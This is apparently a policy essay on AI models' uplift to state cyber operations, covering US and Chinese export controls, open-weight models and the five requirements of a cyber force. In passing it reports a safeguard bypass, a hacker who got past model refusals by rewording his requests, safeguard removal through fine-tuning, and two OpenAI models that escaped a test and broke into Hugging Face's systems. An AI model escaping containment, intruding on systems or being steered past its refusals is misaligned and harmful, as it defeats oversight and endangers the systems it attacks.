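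Neither settles whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users never see its weights or code, and BIS has said in the past that potential access does not count as release. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because the same rules exempt compiled software from the release provision even though experts can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The classification for model weights would have given Commerce firmer ground for controlling the weights themselves, but that classification ended with the Diffusion rule. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

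The courts had little time to rule before the government eased the restrictions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

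The order probably did little to keep hacking capability from foreign states. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the tests did not cover Mythos 5's more advanced capabilities. But the complaint was about what the bypass had exposed, and a foreign state could already get much of that from a model it can download.

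Cody (2026) concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, though the government also gained new safeguards and commitments from the episode.

Allies and middle powers mainly learned that they could lose access to American models overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could run it, regardless of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat both releases as responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train. Their stronger evidence is that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen.

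Washington has less power to restrict access when the model is Chinese. In the summer of 2026, some US officials floated export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Such measures could keep American companies from using the models, but they would not stop someone in Tehran from downloading them.

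### China's draft controls

Beijing is better placed to restrict these releases because the strongest open-weight developers are in China. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. They said one purpose was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

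The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the June directive, in which Commerce restricted access to a model that stayed on American servers. The draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. A foreign customer could keep using a Chinese company's hosted service even if the company could not hand over the model itself.

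The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26 across AI, biomedicine and solar power, but it treats open releases more leniently. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, so the draft would not affect GLM-5.3's published weights. For new releases, China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes automatic licensing for "eligible" open-source exports. The licence would be a formality if officials treated nearly every release as eligible, but smaller states could lose their best source of future models if officials excluded those that are good at writing exploits.

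The consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final version. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft appeared.

China's leaders have reasons both to restrict open-weight models and to keep allowing their release. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not decided how to balance them. Reuters reported the same month that officials had discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But openness also has commercial and diplomatic value. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the products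 around them and gains from the resulting dependence. A state that builds its cyber force on Chinese releases is counting on China to keep allowing them.

### Where could controls work?

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Judging by the record so far, the best chokepoint is the decision to publish a model, which today lies mainly with a few Chinese companies and their government. Large chip purchases are another, because they affect both the training of new models and how many copies a state can run. Purchases of one or two servers are a poor place to intervene, and model files that are already online are an even worse one.

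Gomes doubts that restriction is the right approach. He argues that when governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. He adds that restricting open models addresses only part of the problem, because users can strip the safeguards from some closed models too. He cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20.

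Gomes's argument is convincing for a hospital or ministry in Brazil, which has legitimate uses for a model and might accept supervision in return for access. It is weaker for a hostile intelligence service, which will avoid supervision whatever the alternatives. Restriction might even make such a service easier to detect. Without a good open model, it would have to use a closed one under a false identity, and OpenAI and Microsoft have caught state hackers doing that. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but this is little evidence of how spies would behave.

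Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips. The chips would log large training runs, tie the most powerful models to registered installations and check in periodically with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. The check-ins could in principle constrain a state that only runs downloaded models, and Gomes suggests that chips in offline facilities could verify a licence locally and slow down when it expired. Registration would do little about weights that thousands of people already have. Gomes also concedes that existing chips, which mostly lack these features, will remain in use for years, so a state that buys two servers now could keep running new open models on them without checking in.

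## What can a smaller state do with a downloaded model?

A state with two servers and a copy of GLM-5.3 still needs an organisation that can turn them into a cyber operation. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, counted more than 40 states that had publicly set up a military cyber command in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022). Few of them actively conduct operations. Nakayama (2023), in *No shortcuts*, a review of Smeets's book of the same name, gives the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of those that do. Smeets explains the difference by five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He drew up the list before AI models were much use for hacking, so it is a good baseline for judging what they have changed.

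### The five requirements

Smeets ranks people as the most important part of a state's cyber capability. A model most helps those who do technical work, such as looking for software flaws, writing code and running servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In another, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. Neither used Anthropic's strongest models. The best open-weight models now match some of the Claude models from that period on hacking tests, so a downloaded model could probably do much of the same work.

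But a cyber force also needs strategists, lawyers, people who choose targets, and analysts who can predict how a target organisation will react. It may need agents abroad as well. In the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected information that the United States and Israel used to update and install the virus. A model can translate and summarise intelligence only after somebody has collected it.

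Smeets thinks exploits are perhaps the least important item on the list, although they get most of the attention. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, he says that most military operations use known flaws. The Russian hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2016 used a known flaw in Siemens equipment. Smeets writes in his 2022 essay that vendors take an average of 150 days to fix flaws in industrial control systems, and that their customers can take much longer to install the fix.

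Open models are already good at exploiting slow patching. In Epoch AI's Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 cheaply turned published fixes into working attacks, so a small agency may now need fewer specialists to do the same. If Smeets is right about exploits, though, catching up on them would close only a small part of the gap with leading cyber powers.

Tools are the malware and the software that controls it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that, of 832 accounts in an Anthropic study of misuse, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to help them move around inside a network they had already entered. In Anthropic's September report, a group of Russian spies used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Tools have probably become easier for everyone to write, but they are still hard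 to test. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks knowing what a tool will encounter on a target's network is harder than finding a flaw.

Testing is one reason infrastructure matters. To test Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a replica of part of Iran's centrifuge plant, using centrifuges from Libya. Smeets says many European states have spent a few million on the cyber ranges where their operators train, while the US Army is investing a billion. An agency also needs servers and domain names for each operation. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on these to target people involved in the 2016 US election.

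A downloaded model works offline and can help set up servers, but an attack on another country usually still needs a network connection, which the model can't replace. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) found that Iranian groups had gone through a quiet period before April 2026, most likely because their own government's internet restrictions hindered them.

A model helps least with organisation. The German and Dutch cyber commands need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, which leaves them little use for better exploits and makes it hard to recruit and keep good people. At the time of Smeets's interview, the Dutch command had never deployed independently. Smeets adds that Western forces usually have to promise a specific effect at a specific time without collateral damage, which is much harder than breaking whatever is vulnerable. Iran and North Korea appear to face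 fewer such constraints, so they could start using a model sooner.

A model also does little to solve two problems that apply across Smeets's list. The first is gaining lasting access to a defended network. Britain's GCHQ broke into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom in stages between 2010 and 2011, whereas open models have succeeded on test ranges with no defenders. The second is retaliation, which a middle power has to deal with if it disrupts a great power's systems, however good its code was. Iran, which was at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, has less to lose from exposure than Brazil.

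### Which states have used open models?

The best evidence is about China. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, another probably used it to attack a Taiwanese company's email system, and a third used it to map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI.

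TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and some groups may have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of downloading the weights. It had recorded no incidents involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The best open model's test scores may therefore overstate the capability of the models operators use. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) also describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek against organisations in Asia.

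The first-hand reports on Iran and North Korea mostly describe closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, presumably to Google's own Gemini, whose traffic the company can see. Google thought the resulting arsenal would have been impractical to manage without AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the Iranian group APT42 used generative AI to find email addresses and research targets' business partners. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units associated with Iranian security agencies. The units had used Claude to build tools for watching Iranians.

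There is less evidence that either state uses open models. *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors* (Uko, 2026) reports a 440% rise in attacks that hide malware on public blockchains, and links open-weight models to an increase in attacks. That link does not show who used a model or for what. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* uses Anthropic's cases to infer how Iran may be using open models. This is a guess, though a reasonable one, since switching to an open model is the obvious next step for a group that Anthropic has banned.

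None of these reports documents a middle power using an open model to break into another state's systems. Anthropic did link officials of the United Arab Emirates to a Claude-assisted propaganda campaign with about 300 fake social media accounts, but that campaign did not involve hacking.

The closest example comes from a smaller state that is not a middle power. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that one surveillance system, apparently Mali's, ran on local models, so banning the Claude account did not stop it. A state can evidently build a system with a closed model and keep it running with a local one. But a government usually doesn't need to hack its own phone companies for surveillance, because it has legal power over them.

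Middle powers may be doing this without it being reported, because researchers mostly study other actors. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* covers China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, while *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concentrates on non-state groups. Smeets points out that Western security companies mainly see their clients' networks, whereas Western spies mostly target networks elsewhere. The companies may also be reluctant to expose a government customer. And an agency that runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer.

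### Who can use the best closed models?

A state that wants a more capable model than the open ones usually needs the developer to grant it access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that US government agencies also had access. Britain's AI Security Institute received the model and published an evaluation of it. The EU waited longer, but by early June Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while most other governments got access to neither model.

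Glasswing later grew to roughly 150 organisations, approved in consultation with the US government, but its coverage of developing countries was still thin, according to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East. Fox concludes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that middle powers are losing access to strategically important capabilities. Even an invitation helps little with offence, since Britain's institute got a model to test and the companies got one to find holes in their own systems. US agencies may be using theirs for more than testing and defence.

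Yadav argues that most states should build their cyber defence on open models. His main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into its systems, leaving more than 17,000 log entries. Hugging Face sent the logs to leading commercial models for analysis, but the models refused because the logs were full of attack code. Its staff then analysed them with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so the stolen passwords in the logs never left the company. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face into its restricted programme, but a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta could not count on a similar invitation.

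This is a strong argument for having an open model ready when an attack happens, but a weaker one for using it to prevent attacks. War on the Rocks notes that most water utilities and hospital networks lack the money for security teams that could act quickly on a model's findings. They would have this problem with either GLM-5.2 or Mythos.

Chatham House wants middle powers to share threat information, support cross-border response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, instead of each aligning with Washington or Beijing. It argued that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later Washington's order to Anthropic showed this. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held that month, is more doubtful about joint action. It warns that a coalition building an alternative to US and Chinese technology would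 face serious collective action problems, and that Washington might undermine it with bilateral deals. Coordination seems more promising for warnings and emergency help than for offence, because an exploit loses value as more people learn about it.

Many governments already know how to work with open models. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built them. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, gives this breakdown as of January 2026:

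| How the developers built the model | Projects |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 17 |
| On an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| Both | 4 |

Of the 40 projects, 23 (58%) build at least partly on open weights. Llama accounts for 14 of the 36 uses of a base model and Qwen for five. These projects give governments practice in adapting and hosting a model, but they are weak evidence of hacking ability. Stanford FSI notes that domestic efforts tend to focus on cheaper, multilingual models for underserved markets, and that many lack clear funding and technical expertise.

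### Have open models done the damage people feared?

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it warned that such cyber capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes this warning as an example of exaggeration. According to Yadav, both Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied US regulators to restrict open models.

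Anthropic's September report contains its best evidence and argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies, often with vague prompts that showed little skill.

But he used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are both closed. In more than 1,000 sessions the two models flagged ten violations in total, and he got past those by rewording his requests. The cases in Anthropic's report also involved Claude. This is good evidence that AI provides uplift, but it tells us little about the marginal risk of open weights, which depends on how much a closed model's provider can do to stop misuse. Refusals achieved little in Addis Ababa, but Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught and share what it had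 learned with the authorities. Nobody can do that when a ministry runs the model on its own computers.

Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued earlier in the autumn that the harm had been overstated. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been accidentally released with open weights in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had since reached Mythos's level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

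A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", followed and included GitLab, a widely used platform for software developers. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit only works on people who visit a website the attacker has prepared, so finding the flaw is one of several steps in an attack.

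Disclosures are a poor measure of harm because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and people can fix a flaw once it is public. But Lambert's original evidence was weak too, at least about states. Successful espionage stays hidden, and the Belgacom operation spanned two calendar years, so a quiet month after a model's release is little guide to what intelligence services are doing with it.

### Does the uplift narrow the distance?

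Experts from the London School of Economics and Microsoft, quoted by Resilience Media, warn that if AI comes to determine offensive cyber capability, whoever has the strongest model will have the strongest cyberweapon. Smeets's list suggests that AI determines it only in part, so how much a state gains from an open model should depend on what it lacked before.

Suppose a model makes technical work ten times faster for everyone but does not speed up anything else, such as collecting intelligence or getting approval. The table gives made-up figures for the weeks of staff time one operation takes.

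| | Technical work | Other work | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 20 | 30 | 50 | 32 |
| Small agency short of programmers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 37 |
| Small agency short of programmers and intelligence | 70 | 90 | 160 | 97 |

The agency that only lacked programmers used to need twice as much time as the great power and now needs 16% more. The agency that also lacked intelligence still needs three times as much. Giving the great power a closed model that is twice as fast again only cuts its total from 32 weeks to 31. North Korea and Iran have experienced operators, so they are probably closer to the first agency, while a middle power starting from scratch is probably closer to the second.

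However, the table covers a single operation, and a great power can run many at once. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated process found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. A great power's larger stock of chips gives it an advantage in this kind of search. China's state-affiliated hackers have more than doubled their attacks without the best open model. The gap in the number of operations could therefore grow even as smaller states and great powers come to need similar amounts of time for each one.

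Scale also helps defenders. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term, while slow organisations adapt, and defenders in the long term. Large American companies with early access to the best models will probably adapt first, and hospitals and utilities in poorer countries last. A smaller state's new capability will therefore probably work best against its neighbours. A downloaded model may change the balance between two middle powers more than between either of them and the United States.
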